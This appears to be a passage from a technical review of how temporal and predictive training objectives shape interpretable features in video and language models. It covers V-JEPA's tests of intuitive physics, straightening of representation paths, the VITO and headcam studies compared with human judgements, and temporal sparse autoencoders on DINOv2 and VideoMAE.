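Many Kinetics actions are recognisable from the objects in view, but recognising those in Something-Something-v2 requires information about motion. Predicting features rather than pixels helped with appearance but hardly at all with motion. This is a little surprising, since the argument against predicting pixels is that it distracts from what happens in a video.

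In *You Don't Need Strong Assumptions*, Daithankar, Gladstone and colleagues separate appearance from motion by training one encoder for frames and another for the change between frames. The encoders are trained so that the features of the current frame plus the encoded change match the features of the next frame. The second encoder receives the difference between the two frames, so it has to describe the change rather than forecast it. An additional loss, taken from the image model DINO, prevents collapse. On outlining objects in street scenes, their small model scored 37.5, compared with 39.9 for DINO trained on the same videos. The separate motion vector seems a promising place to look for interpretable features, but this score doesn't measure interpretability.

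### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists show infants possible and impossible events and measure how long they look. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapted this test to V-JEPA, using pairs of possible and impossible videos that differed in one event, such as whether a ball that rolls behind a screen comes out again. The model predicted the features of upcoming frames, and the paper measured surprise as the distance between the predicted features and those of the actual frames. The model was correct on a pair if its surprise was greater for the impossible video, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

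V-JEPA was correct for 98% of pairs in the development set of the IntPhys benchmark, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel. The table gives results for a smaller V-JEPA model, averaged over five training runs, next to untrained networks:

| Property | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Objects continue to exist (IntPhys) | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects keep their shape (IntPhys) | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Unsupported objects fall (GRASP) | 98.1% | 58.4% |
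| Gravity (GRASP) | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia (GRASP) | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| Objects continue to exist (InfLevel) | 72.1% | 52.5% |

There was no significant gain for colour constancy, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or for gravity and solidity in InfLevel. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a model may need to interact with objects to learn about them. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) raises the same doubt in its title.

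VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only marginally better than untrained networks. It was also trained on different videos, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting pixels. Two language-based models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did about as badly. They had to identify the impossible video in a text answer, and both date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

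The experiments on masking are more informative about time. V-JEPA isn't trained to forecast, because its masks hide the same region from the first frame to the last. When Garrido and colleagues also hid the final quarter of each clip, which makes forecasting part of the training, the IntPhys score was slightly lower. Hiding random pieces instead of large blocks lowered the score by only about 5 points. The choice of videos mattered more. A model trained only on Something-Something-v2 scored almost at chance, while one trained on 128 hours of tutorial videos scored more than 70% on every IntPhys property. These results support learning from video by predicting features, but they don't show that the model has to predict forward in time.

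They also don't show that anyone can interpret the features. Surprise is a single number that depends on the whole encoder and predictor, so we can't tell from a high score which features represent the ball behind the screen. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, Tjitrahardja (2026) tried to interpret features more directly by applying a sparse autoencoder to V-JEPA 2, and found tentative descriptions for five of ten selected features.

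### Straight paths through feature space

Prediction becomes especially simple if features move in a straight line. For successive representations $z_t$, let $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ be the step from one to the next. The curvature is the angle between neighbouring steps:

$$c_t = \arccos \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|} .$$

If three successive points are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the steps between them are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the curvature is 90°. Repeating the first step predicts $(2,0)$ as the third point, an error of 1.41. If the third point is instead $(2, 0.2)$, the curvature is 11° and the error is only 0.2. However, curvature doesn't depend on the length of the steps. If the third point is $(5,0)$, the curvature is zero but the error is 3. The steadiness constraint of Jayaraman and Grauman is stricter because it requires the steps to be equal in both length and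 direction.

Even simple motion traces a strongly curved path in pixel space. When a single bright dot moves one pixel to the right in each frame, each step turns one pixel off and the next one on. The angle between successive steps is 120°, about the same as for unrelated frames. A feature that records the dot's position instead moves in a straight line.

Human perception seems to straighten natural videos in this way. In an experiment published in 2019, observers saw three images in quick succession, with the middle one identical to either the first or the last, and reported which of those two was different. More frequent correct answers indicated that the two frames were further apart in perception. The distance from a clip's first frame to its last equals the sum of the steps in between if the path is straight, and is shorter if the path curves. The experimenters used these distances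 to estimate curvature for 12 natural clips and 18 observers. The median curvature was 23° lower in perception than in pixels. Simulated observers who did no straightening showed a 4° increase, so the estimation method doesn't explain the result.

The same observers saw artificial clips in which the first frame faded into the last. These clips are straight in pixels, but their estimated perceptual curvature was 53°, well above the 29° that estimation error alone would produce. The visual system therefore doesn't straighten every sequence. A conference abstract, *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories*, reports that curvature fell by 40° to 59° for natural clips in different parts of the visual field. Networks trained to classify still images did not straighten natural clips.

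Niu, Savin and Simoncelli (2024), in *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences*, used straightness as a training objective. Their loss is the negative cosine of the angle between successive steps of the representation. A constant representation, or one that moves at the same rate whatever the input, would satisfy this loss, so they added one term that keeps every feature varying and another that discourages correlations between features. For comparison, they kept these two terms and trained the same network with an invariance objective, which makes the features of frames from the same sequence as similar as possible.

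The training sequences showed handwritten digits that moved, grew, shrank or rotated. Both objectives preserved the identity of the digit, but only straightening also preserved its location, size and orientation. Training with straightening on shuffled frames gave poor results for all of these, so frame order was essential. This is good evidence that a predictive objective can keep factors that strict slowness discards. Continuing the last step also predicted the next frame well, except when a digit bounced off an edge or stopped growing and began to shrink.

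It's less clear whether the features are easier to interpret. Niu and colleagues found nearly parallel paths for the same digit undergoing the same transformation, and nearly perpendicular ones for different combinations of digit and transformation. If paths are also nearly perpendicular when two different digits undergo the same transformation, a growing 3 moves in a different direction from a growing 7, and no single feature represents growth. Rotating the representation space also leaves straightness unchanged, so optimizing for straightness doesn't push individual coordinates to match individual factors.

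### Straightness in other vision models

Straightness can also develop without a loss that rewards it. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a model's latent paths became straighter as it learned to predict its own features in a simulated pushing task. They ended up straighter than those of PLDM, a model with an explicit loss for smoothness between successive states. Such a loss can shorten the steps between states without lining them up. According to *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026), an explicit straightening loss can reduce curvature further and improve planning.

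*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) found that paths in DINO's feature space were highly curved. After straightening, the distance between the current state and the goal better indicated how much of the route remained. A person can interpret that distance directly, although it is a property of the whole representation, not of a single feature.

*Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token* (2026) measured an average curvature of 75° for its model, CroBo, and 103° for DINOv2 on a standard set of natural videos. A random walk in many dimensions would have about 90°, so neither model's features follow a nearly straight path. As a person in one clip walked right and then left, CroBo's features moved back and forth along their main direction of variation. This direction is interpretable, but the evidence comes from one video, and the direction was chosen to fit it.

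### Language models

Next-token prediction also seems to straighten a model's representations of text. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured the angles between successive token-to-token steps in Gemma-2-27B's representations. In 600 natural passages, curvature fell from the first layer to the middle layers, then rose again towards the output. The drop was smaller when they shuffled the tokens.

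They also placed 36 words on a hidden six-by-six grid and gave the model a random walk over it, written as a list of words. As the walk grew longer, the model assigned higher scores to the neighbours of the current word, even on short routes that had not occurred before, and its paths through the middle layers became straighter. Across five context lengths, the correlation between straightness and the score advantage of neighbours was 0.87.

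So prediction can teach a model which places are next to each other, which is the minimum for a map-like code. But straightness doesn't show where a word lies on the grid or whether any feature represents a single place. The successor representation is a reason for caution, because its eigenvectors describe the layout of an environment with patterns that extend across the whole environment.

Straightness is also not a general sign that a model has understood its context. When Hosseini and colleagues gave Gemma a series of solved examples followed by a new question, the paths became straighter only where the fixed template repeated, and the straightening did not track whether the answer was right. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) finds that direction barely persists from one word to the next at the layer that makes the prediction.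 *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) finds that straightening is concentrated at the last word of a sentence, just before a peak in surprisal, which measures how unlikely the model considered a word.

In these language models, any straightening is a by-product of predicting tokens. A developer could add a second loss that trains the model to predict its next hidden state from the current one. The token loss would guard against complete collapse, because a constant state can't predict different words. But the next state also has to represent the next word, which is partly unpredictable. The second loss would therefore push the model to represent less of what is new in each word and more of what carries over, such as the subject of the passage. This might produce more features like "this passage is about genetics". Testing this would require training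 the same model with and without the second loss and applying the same dictionary method and interpretability scores to both.

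## Comparing video-trained features with human judgement

People learn to see in a moving world, and their perception seems to straighten natural videos. A network trained on video might therefore represent images more as people do than one trained on photographs. Several studies compare the two kinds of network, but many change both the training data and the objective, so it is often unclear which change made the difference.

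### VITO and errors on shape

An early positive result comes from VITO, a method that Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*. VITO draws frames at random from a 2.56-second clip, crops and recolours them, and trains a network with InfoNCE to match them, using frames from other videos as decoys. Before the network combines the features of different image regions, a small attention module gives each region a weight. The module lowers the loss by giving more weight to content that is likely to appear in the other frame and that distinguishes the clip from other videos.

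VITO's loss doesn't use human labels, but labels influenced its training through the choice of videos. For each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the researchers retrieved 5,000 clips with the category's name or a synonym in the title. They kept a clip only if an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labels detected the category in at least one of the first 100 frames. About 1.18 million of the 5 million clips remained, and these make up the dataset VideoNet.

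The main test concerns shape. Image classifiers often rely on texture, while people can recognise an object from its outline. The test images are edge drawings, blurred or noisy pictures, and pictures that give one object the texture of another. A linear classifier on top of the network's features names the object, and the score measures whether the network and people fail on the same images. If a person is right on a share $p_h$ of the images and the network on a share $p_m$, they would agree by chance on

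$$c_{exp} = p_h\,p_m + (1-p_h)(1-p_m)$$

of them, counting an image as agreement when both are right or both are wrong. If they actually agree on a share $c_{obs}$, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}} .$$

If a model and a person are each right on 80% of the images, they would agree on 68% by chance. Agreement on 84% would then give an error consistency of 0.5.

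In his thesis, *Towards aligning artificial and biological vision systems with self-supervised representation learning*, Parthasarathy (2024) reports an error consistency of 0.422 for VITO. With the same architecture, a network trained on ImageNet labels scored 0.329, the static self-supervised methods DINO and MoCLR scored 0.291 and 0.335, and a network trained to resist adversarial changes to images scored 0.389. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, scored higher than VITO, at 0.482.

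Training on video doesn't guarantee human-like errors. Three earlier video methods scored 0.269, 0.258 and 0.054, worse than most of the image-trained networks. The lowest score was for R3M, which learned from first-person video using temporal contrast and language. Its features support only 13% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so its low score may have more to do with unfamiliar objects than with shape.

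### How much the choice of videos explains

Parthasarathy also trained versions of VITO that lack one of its components. MoCLR, the static baseline, matches two altered crops of the same image.

| Method | Training data | Matching views come from | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCLR | ImageNet | One photograph | 0.335 |
| MoCLR | VideoNet | One frame | 0.224 |
| VITO without time | VideoNet | One frame | 0.323 |
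| VITO with simpler pooling | VideoNet | Different frames | 0.359 |
| VITO | AudioSet | Different frames | 0.401 |
| VITO | VideoNet | Different frames | 0.422 |

The fairest test of the temporal objective compares VITO with a version that takes all its views from one frame. The data and architecture are the same, and taking views from different frames raises the score by 0.099. Replacing VideoNet with AudioSet, an existing video collection not matched to ImageNet, lowers it by only 0.021, so the selection of videos explains little of this result. Selection matters much more for ordinary recognition. On clear frames from a video version of ImageNet, accuracy was 70.6% with VideoNet and 55.7% with AudioSet.

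There is good evidence that matching across time helps a network trained on video frames, but weaker evidence that video is a better source than photographs. VITO uses attention weights to combine features from two layers of the network. Without the attention weights or the second layer, its score falls to 0.359, only slightly above MoCLR trained on ImageNet. A fair comparison would need a static network with VITO's pooling, trained on ImageNet photographs, and the ablations don't include one.

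### Where people look

A second test uses ClickMe, a dataset in which people marked the parts of an image that help identify the object. The score is the rank correlation between a network's importance map and the human map, relative to how well people agree with one another. VITO scored 47.7, CLIP 41.8, the network trained on ImageNet labels 34.4 and MoCLR 21.4. A network that other researchers trained specifically to match human importance maps scored 45.5.

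These scores are harder to compare because the maps come from different procedures. The maps for VITO and CLIP are learned attention weights, while those for the other networks show how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the output. CLIP is therefore the closest comparison, but it differs from VITO in its data, objective and attention design. A version of VITO without its temporal component would have been more informative, but the five networks don't include one.

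People also don't always look at stable content. In one example from *Self-supervised video pretraining yields robust and more human-aligned visual representations* (2022), a later version of the VITO paper, the attention weights are higher on a static picture than on the animated characters next to it.

### Video from a child's head

Footage from a head-mounted camera is closer to what people learn from than selected internet clips are. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) used recordings of three children between 6 and 32 months old. They divided each child's footage into 288-second episodes and trained a network to tell which episode a frame came from. The child with 221 hours of video had about 2,760 episodes. The task is nearly the same as time-contrastive learning, but the aim was to learn useful features rather than to recover independent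 sources.

The tests measured how well a linear classifier could recognise everyday categories such as cat, chair and car. People use these categories, but the tests didn't collect any human judgements. Temporal classification did better than two contrastive networks trained on the same footage, one static and one temporal, and in some cases better than a network trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on the other two children's videos also worked on frames from the first child, so the features weren't specific to one home.

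All three methods used the same footage, so the footage can't explain the difference. Using a temporal objective can't explain it alone either, since the temporal contrastive network also did worse than temporal classification. That network matched frames only 0.2 seconds apart, while temporal classification treats all frames within almost five minutes as belonging together. Shorter episodes lowered temporal classification's accuracy, which suggests that the timescale matters. But the methods also use different losses, so the comparison doesn't show whether timescale explains the difference.

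The training footage also affects the features. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) finds that networks trained on one child's headcam video represent objects less distinctly and are more sensitive to the background than networks trained on ImageNet. Objects are less often centered in headcam video than in photographs.

### Gaze, slowness and objects that belong together

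People see sharply only near the point they are looking at. Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, using Ego4D, a collection of about 3,600 hours of first-person video. Eye trackers recorded gaze for 45 of these hours, and a separate model predicted it for the rest. The researchers cropped each frame around the gaze point and trained a contrastive network to match crops taken up to three seconds apart.

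With a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, this raised the average accuracy at recognising individual objects from 59.0% to 67.0%. The baseline used whole frames and no temporal matching, so this gain combines two changes. The researchers then varied them separately:

- With the crops fixed, matching across time improved recognition in nearly every group of tests. The exception was recognition of broad categories by a vision transformer.
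- Medium-sized crops made the network rely more on the object and less on the background. This is an effect of the input and not of the temporal objective, but it reduces the problem of static backgrounds in temporal matching.
- Crops around the gaze point were better than crops from the centre of the frame, by about 4 points for individual objects but less than half a point for broad categories.

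The crops also have a cost. The transformer's accuracy at recognising scenes fell from 44.5% to 39.8%.

Temporal matching may also teach a network which objects belong together. Someone in a kitchen looks at a knife, then a pan, then the fridge, so a representation that changes slowly over time should place these objects close to one another. *Learning Object Semantic Similarity with Self-Supervision* (2024) found this effect in simulated sequences, but the researchers chose which objects followed one another.

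Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested the idea on real video. They counted how often objects appear together in labelled photographs and turned the counts into a vector for each object. They then used centred kernel alignment to measure how closely the network's arrangement of the objects matches that of the vectors. The score is 1 when two arrangements are the same up to rotation and overall scale.

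| Input | ResNet-50, static | ResNet-50, temporal | Transformer, static | Transformer, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frames | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.453 | 0.487 |
| Crops around the gaze | 0.320 | 0.325 | 0.406 | 0.481 |

The temporal version scores higher in all four comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.075. The temporal objective therefore seems to have an effect of its own, whether the input is whole frames or crops. The smallest difference may be due to chance, because the repeated runs varied only the co-occurrence vectors, not the network training. The temporal networks score slightly higher with whole frames than with crops, probably because whole frames often show several objects at once.

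Even the temporal networks miss some obvious groups. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* reports in an appendix that the model places pizza close to refrigerator but fails to connect cup, fork and banana. The score also measures agreement with photograph statistics rather than with human judgement, and people might group a banana with other fruit as readily as with a fork.

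### Odd-one-out judgements and strong image models

The odd-one-out task measures human similarity judgements. Its largest dataset, THINGS, contains 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people about images of 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). The task seems to reward knowledge of what things are more than knowledge of how they look. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks and Human* (2025) argues that this favours networks trained with labels or captions. Self-supervised image networks performed close to chance in its test, which matched each network's arrangement of objects to the human one without using information about which object was which.

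Networks don't need to be trained on video to match human judgements well. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), networks trained on photographs with very coarse labels agreed better with the THINGS judgements than every other network in a broad comparison, including versions of DINO and CLIP. Many of the other networks had been trained on far more images. To be the best way to produce human-like similarity, a temporal objective would have to beat this result, which was achieved with still images but also with supervision.

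Photographs of single objects may be an unfair test for video models, since nothing happens in them. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, used 250 three-second clips of two people interacting. They collected 49,484 odd-one-out judgements from 245 participants, whom they asked to focus on what the people in the clips were doing. They scored each network by the squared rank correlation between its clip similarities and those in the human data. Noise in the human data limits this score to about 0.213.

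| Network | Squared correlation | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 (smaller, distilled version) | 0.058 | 57.6% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.086 | 63.9% |
| X3D-M, the best video network | 0.124 | 68.5% |
| MPNet, a text model that receives captions | 0.134 | 70.4% |

None of the 12 video networks and two image networks matched human judgements as well as the text model, MPNet, even though the people saw no captions. The test had only 368 triplets, so X3D-M trailed MPNet by about seven answers and V-JEPA 2 by about 24. V-JEPA 2's training objective, predicting the features of hidden video regions, therefore doesn't seem to produce features that capture which social scenes people find alike.

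Garcia and Isik adjusted less than 2% of V-JEPA 2's parameters to fit human judgements about 200 of the clips, and its score on the other 50 doubled to 0.172. A smaller V-JEPA 2.1 model reached 0.165 when trained in the same way, but only 0.123 when trained on similarities between captions instead of human judgements. The pretrained networks probably already contained much of the relevant information, but it had too little effect on the distances between their representations of clips. Learning from video may therefore supply the information without making the representation human-like.

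Comparisons between leading image and video models rarely isolate the effect of the training objective. *V-JEPA 2* reports 84.6% accuracy on ImageNet, so a video model can now recognise photographs well, but the paper notes that the encoders it compares learned from different data. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) avoids this problem by training image networks on the same clips, either to match different frames of a clip or to match crops of a single frame.

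Agreement with a text model is measured as the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. Matching different frames raised agreement from 0.059 to 0.067 when the text model had learned to match different captions of the same clip, and from 0.039 to 0.043 when it had learned from parts of a single caption. Chance agreement is 0.01. The gain appeared in all three training runs but was small. DINOv2, whose own training matches crops, agreed more with the crop-trained network than with the frame-trained one. Agreement between two models may therefore mainly reflect how similar their training pairs were, so neither comparison replaces asking people.

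### Letting people use the features

Researchers can also test whether people can use the features. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed participants a target image and a second image that they could change with sliders. Each slider controlled one feature of a network that generates images from features. Participants tried to make the second image closely match the target, and could give up after trying for a set time. Someone who understands what each slider controls, such as size or horizontal position, can set the sliders directly, while someone who doesn't has to experiment.

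The first datasets had five known factors each. dSprites shows simple shapes, and the other dataset, Sinelines, shows curves of the form

$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5) .$$

For each dataset, 15 people recruited online used three generators: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, and one whose sliders were the true factors.

| Dataset | Generator | DCI disentanglement | Targets matched |
|---|---|---|---|
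| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 63% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% |

People did better with more disentangled features, which is direct evidence that disentanglement helps them. Comments from a small pilot study also support this. One participant named all five true factors of dSprites almost immediately but couldn't work out what the autoencoder's sliders did.

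On handwritten digits, which have no agreed list of true factors, 15 people per model matched 38% of targets with the autoencoder, 40% with the VAE and 62% with a method that pushes features towards independence. The best result, 73%, came from a version of this method that also used digit labels and had a separate control for the digit. With so few people per model, only the difference between this version and the autoencoder is reasonably clear. The study may understate the differences, because the researchers excluded participants who matched no digits, which happened more often with the hardest models.

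Ross and colleagues also tried a more familiar kind of test, which failed. They showed participants example images for low, medium and high values of one feature, then asked which level a new image had. For Sinelines, participants answered 81% of questions correctly with the autoencoder and only 65% with the true factors. Participants could match pictures by eye without understanding the feature, and some true factors were hard to judge. For example, a wave looks the same at both ends of its phase range.

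This helps to explain why Klindt and colleagues saw no difference between SlowVAE and β-VAE when they varied one feature at a time and looked at the images. Even perfect and badly mixed features can look alike in such images. SlowVAE's higher DCI scores on dSprites suggest that its sliders would be easier to use, but the slider study tested no generators with a temporal objective. The task also suits only small generators, because hundreds of sliders would probably overwhelm people even if the features were well separated.

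### Whole representations and single features

Rotating the features would make the sliders much harder to use, but it would not change the similarity scores, and a linear classifier can undo it. VITO's more human-like errors and the object groups in first-person video are therefore properties of whole representations rather than of individual features.

These scores can mislead, even as measures of whole representations, if researchers first fit the network to human data. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) fitted a linear transformation of each network's features to the THINGS judgements. The similarity structures of different networks typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting and were much more alike afterwards. A good fit may therefore reflect the human data more than the training objective.

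Orhan and colleagues did examine single features in their headcam network. If $a$ is a feature's average response to the category that activates it most and $b$ its average response to the others, their selectivity index is

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b} ,$$

which is 1 for a feature that responds to one category only and 0 for one that responds equally to all. Some features were selective for categories such as computer or car seat, but most were not very selective. The network could support accurate recognition because the information was spread over many features.

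A low index doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless. A feature that responds to everything in a kitchen would score poorly even though anyone could name it, and temporal matching tends to group objects this way. The paper also reports the index only for its best temporal network, so we can't tell whether a static objective would have produced more selective features from the same footage.

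## Sparse features extracted from video models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed for networks that spread information over many features, like the headcam network. Dokme and Vishwanath studied the role of time by applying the same kind of SAE to an image model and a video model, and by adding temporal losses to the SAE itself.

### One kind of dictionary, two models

Both models stayed frozen, and the main results use their final layers. DINOv2, the image model, represents each of 16 frames as 256 patches. VideoMAE, the video model, represents each of 8 time steps as 196 patches. Each patch is a vector of 768 numbers in both models. The standard SAE treats every patch as a separate sample and keeps the 64 largest of its 6,144 feature activations. It was trained on 10,000 clips from Something-Something-v2, which shows people handling objects in 174 kinds of action. Kinetics-400 was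 a second dataset.

On the monosemanticity score, which here compares clips instead of images, VideoMAE's features got about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36. But both models scored about 0.68 when Dokme and Vishwanath used CLIP to judge how similar the clips were, so the gap may not reflect an advantage of training on video.

Even a real gap between VideoMAE and DINOv2 would have been evidence about only one temporal objective. VideoMAE is trained to fill in hidden pixels of a video, and its loss doesn't reward slowly changing features, matching between neighbouring moments, or forecasting. VideoMAE had also been trained on Something-Something-v2 itself, while DINOv2 had been trained on other images.

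### How the similarity measure creates a gap

Dokme and Vishwanath attribute the gap to biases that DINOv2 and VideoMAE share as self-supervised models. This can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv2 has even more biases in common with itself, yet its features got the low score. The paper is also inconsistent about which model they used to score the features. The text names DINOv2 for both sets of features, but the table labels the scores "own", as if they had used each model to score its own features.

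If each model was its own judge, the gap has a simple explanation. Suppose all of a model's embeddings have a common direction, which accounts for a share $s$ of their squared length. If the remaining parts of two embeddings have a cosine similarity of $r$, the overall similarity is

$$s + (1-s)\,r .$$

With $r=0.3$, the similarity is 0.35 when $s=0.07$ and 0.96 when $s=0.94$, so the same degree of resemblance can produce both scores. The 0.94 is an illustration, since Dokme and Vishwanath don't report how similar VideoMAE's embeddings of unrelated clips are.

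In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) measured this effect in other models. On a varied set of photographs, the average cosine similarity between two images was 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for the vision-language model BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. Monosemanticity scores for the same SAEs were consistently highest when computed with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

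CLIP is therefore not a neutral measure either. A feature that fired at random on those photographs would score about 0.52, and it would probably score higher on Something-Something-v2, where most clips show hands and objects on a table. Dokme and Vishwanath's CLIP-based scores for nine dictionaries all lie between 0.668 and 0.683. The two models' features may be equally monosemantic, or the CLIP-based score may not be able to distinguish them on these clips.

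Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that doesn't need an external judge. It measures how much the other active features overlap between pairs of images that activate a given feature. One feature that fired on a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food scored about 0.3 on the usual measure but only 0.05 on theirs. On neighbouring video frames, however, their score would favour temporal SAEs almost by construction, because the contrastive loss used to train these SAEs rewards the same kind of overlap.

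### Features that flicker

The second main result is that the standard SAE's features were less temporally coherent than DINOv2's raw coordinates. The correlation between one frame and the next averaged 0.277 for the SAE features and 0.435 for the raw coordinates. A feature for a hand pushing an object might be active in the third frame, turn off in the fourth and return in the sixth, which makes it hard to use the feature to follow the hand through the clip.

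Dokme and Vishwanath blame the hard selection of the top 64 features. If the 64th-largest activation is 1.00 and the 65th is 0.99, the SAE keeps the first and sets the second to zero. A tiny change in the next frame can reverse their order, so the first drops to zero and the second jumps from zero to about 1.

This is plausible, but their own test doesn't confirm it. They replaced hard selection with sparsemax, a smoother rule, and trained with a temporal loss. Across eight settings, the correlation varied between 0.12 and 0.36 without a clear trend. The setting with the best action recognition had a correlation of 0.261, lower than the 0.291 that hard selection reached with the same loss. All the sparsemax versions also reconstructed the activations worse than always outputting the mean activation would have.

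### Contrastive losses for video patches

To reduce the flicker, Dokme and Vishwanath adapted the temporal SAE that Bhalla and colleagues had developed for text. They tried three InfoNCE losses on the SAE's feature activations:

- **Temporal:** A patch's partner is the patch at the same position in the next frame. The decoys are other patches from the same clip and from other clips.
- **Separate:** A second loss also matches horizontally adjacent patches within a frame.
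- **Raster:** All patches form one long sequence, row by row and then frame by frame, and a single loss matches neighbours in this sequence.

They combined the first two with Matryoshka nesting, using the same 20% split as Bhalla and colleagues. The table shows the best setting they found for each variant on DINOv2, and the last row shows the setting chosen for coherence. Reconstruction is the share of variance explained, and the action probe is a linear classifier for the 174 actions.

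| Dictionary | Correlation between frames | Action probe | Monosemanticity | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw DINOv2) | 0.435 | 17.4% | – | – |
| Standard | 0.277 | 19.1% | 0.359 | 0.454 |
| Temporal | 0.299 | 20.2% | 0.337 | 0.320 |
| Separate | 0.290 | 20.2% | 0.333 | 0.318 |
| Raster | 0.306 | 18.3% | 0.375 | 0.418 |
| Temporal, nested | 0.360 | 20.4% | 0.334 | 0.334 |
| Separate, nested | 0.358 | 19.7% | 0.326 | 0.310 |
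| Temporal, nested, most coherent | 0.462 | 19.1% | 0.321 | 0.281 |

A stronger contrastive loss makes features steadier but worsens reconstruction. The steadiest dictionary is more coherent than the raw coordinates, but it has the lowest monosemanticity score and is no better than the standard SAE at recognising actions. Monosemanticity scores are safer to compare here than between models, because all these dictionaries come from the same model and were scored by the same judge. By this measure, matching across time made features slightly less interpretable.

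The gains in coherence are also hard to attribute to temporal information. In the raster sequence for a whole clip, only 15 of 4,095 neighbouring pairs span two frames, and these link the bottom-right corner of one frame to the top-left corner of the next. The raster loss is therefore almost entirely spatial, yet it raised the correlation between frames slightly more than the temporal loss did. Adding nesting to the temporal loss raised the correlation by 0.061, compared with 0.022 for the temporal loss alone. The comparison doesn't include a nested SAE without a contrastive loss, so we can't tell how much of the larger gain depends on the temporal loss.

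One result does favour the contrastive variants. Dokme and Vishwanath took the eight clips that most activated each of 50 top features and counted how many shared the most common action. The average was 1.36 for the standard SAE, 1.60 for the temporal variant and 1.74 for the raster variant. The lowest possible count is 1, so most features still responded to clips of many different actions. The raster variant, which again did best, uses a mostly spatial loss.

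### Controls on the temporal gain

A simple alternative to a temporal loss is to smooth the standard SAE's features after training. Dokme and Vishwanath tried moving averages, which lowered probe accuracy to between 7% and 8%. They conclude that a learned objective does more than smooth the features. But the correlation they report after averaging is 0.280, hardly above the original 0.277. In a long series, the averages they describe would produce a correlation of at least 0.5 even if the original frames were unrelated. Clips of 16 frames lower such estimates, but probably not by this much, so I would not rely on this baseline to argue for learned objectives.

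The feature ablation gives clearer results. Dokme and Vishwanath trained a probe, set its most heavily weighted features to zero and tested it again without retraining. Removing ten features lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9% for the temporal dictionary, but only from 19.1% to 18.1% for the standard one. Removing ten random features made almost no difference. The temporal loss therefore seems to concentrate information about actions in a few features, which would save time for anyone inspecting the dictionary. However, removing 100 features from the temporal dictionary left accuracy at 16.1%, higher than after removing ten, so the pattern is erratic. The test also changes only the probe's input, so it doesn't show that DINOv2 itself uses these features. Nor does it show that people can name them.

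Another control used an SAE whose decoder directions were fixed at random values, so only the encoder could learn. It explained 58% of the variance in activations averaged over each clip, compared with 91% for a fully trained SAE. But a probe on its features recognised actions almost as accurately (19.6% against 19.7%). Probe accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether the dictionary's directions are meaningful, and the temporal variant's gain of about one point is weak evidence that its features are easier to understand.

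Text-to-video search gave a similar result. With DINOv2, the top-ranked clip showed the action described in the query for 4.6% of queries using raw coordinates, 13.0% using the standard SAE and 13.1% using the temporal SAE. Nearly all of the improvement came from the sparse dictionary.

The effect of the temporal loss also depends on the layer. At layer 7 of DINOv2, the loss reduced probe accuracy from 11.3% to 2.4%, apparently because the contrastive term overwhelmed reconstruction. It had little effect at any layer of VideoMAE. Dokme and Vishwanath suggest that VideoMAE's training on video already provides the structure that the loss is meant to add. VideoMAE's layer 7 was also much better for recognising actions than its final layer (32.9% against 15.9%), so comparing the two models at their final layers leaves out some of VideoMAE's most useful features.

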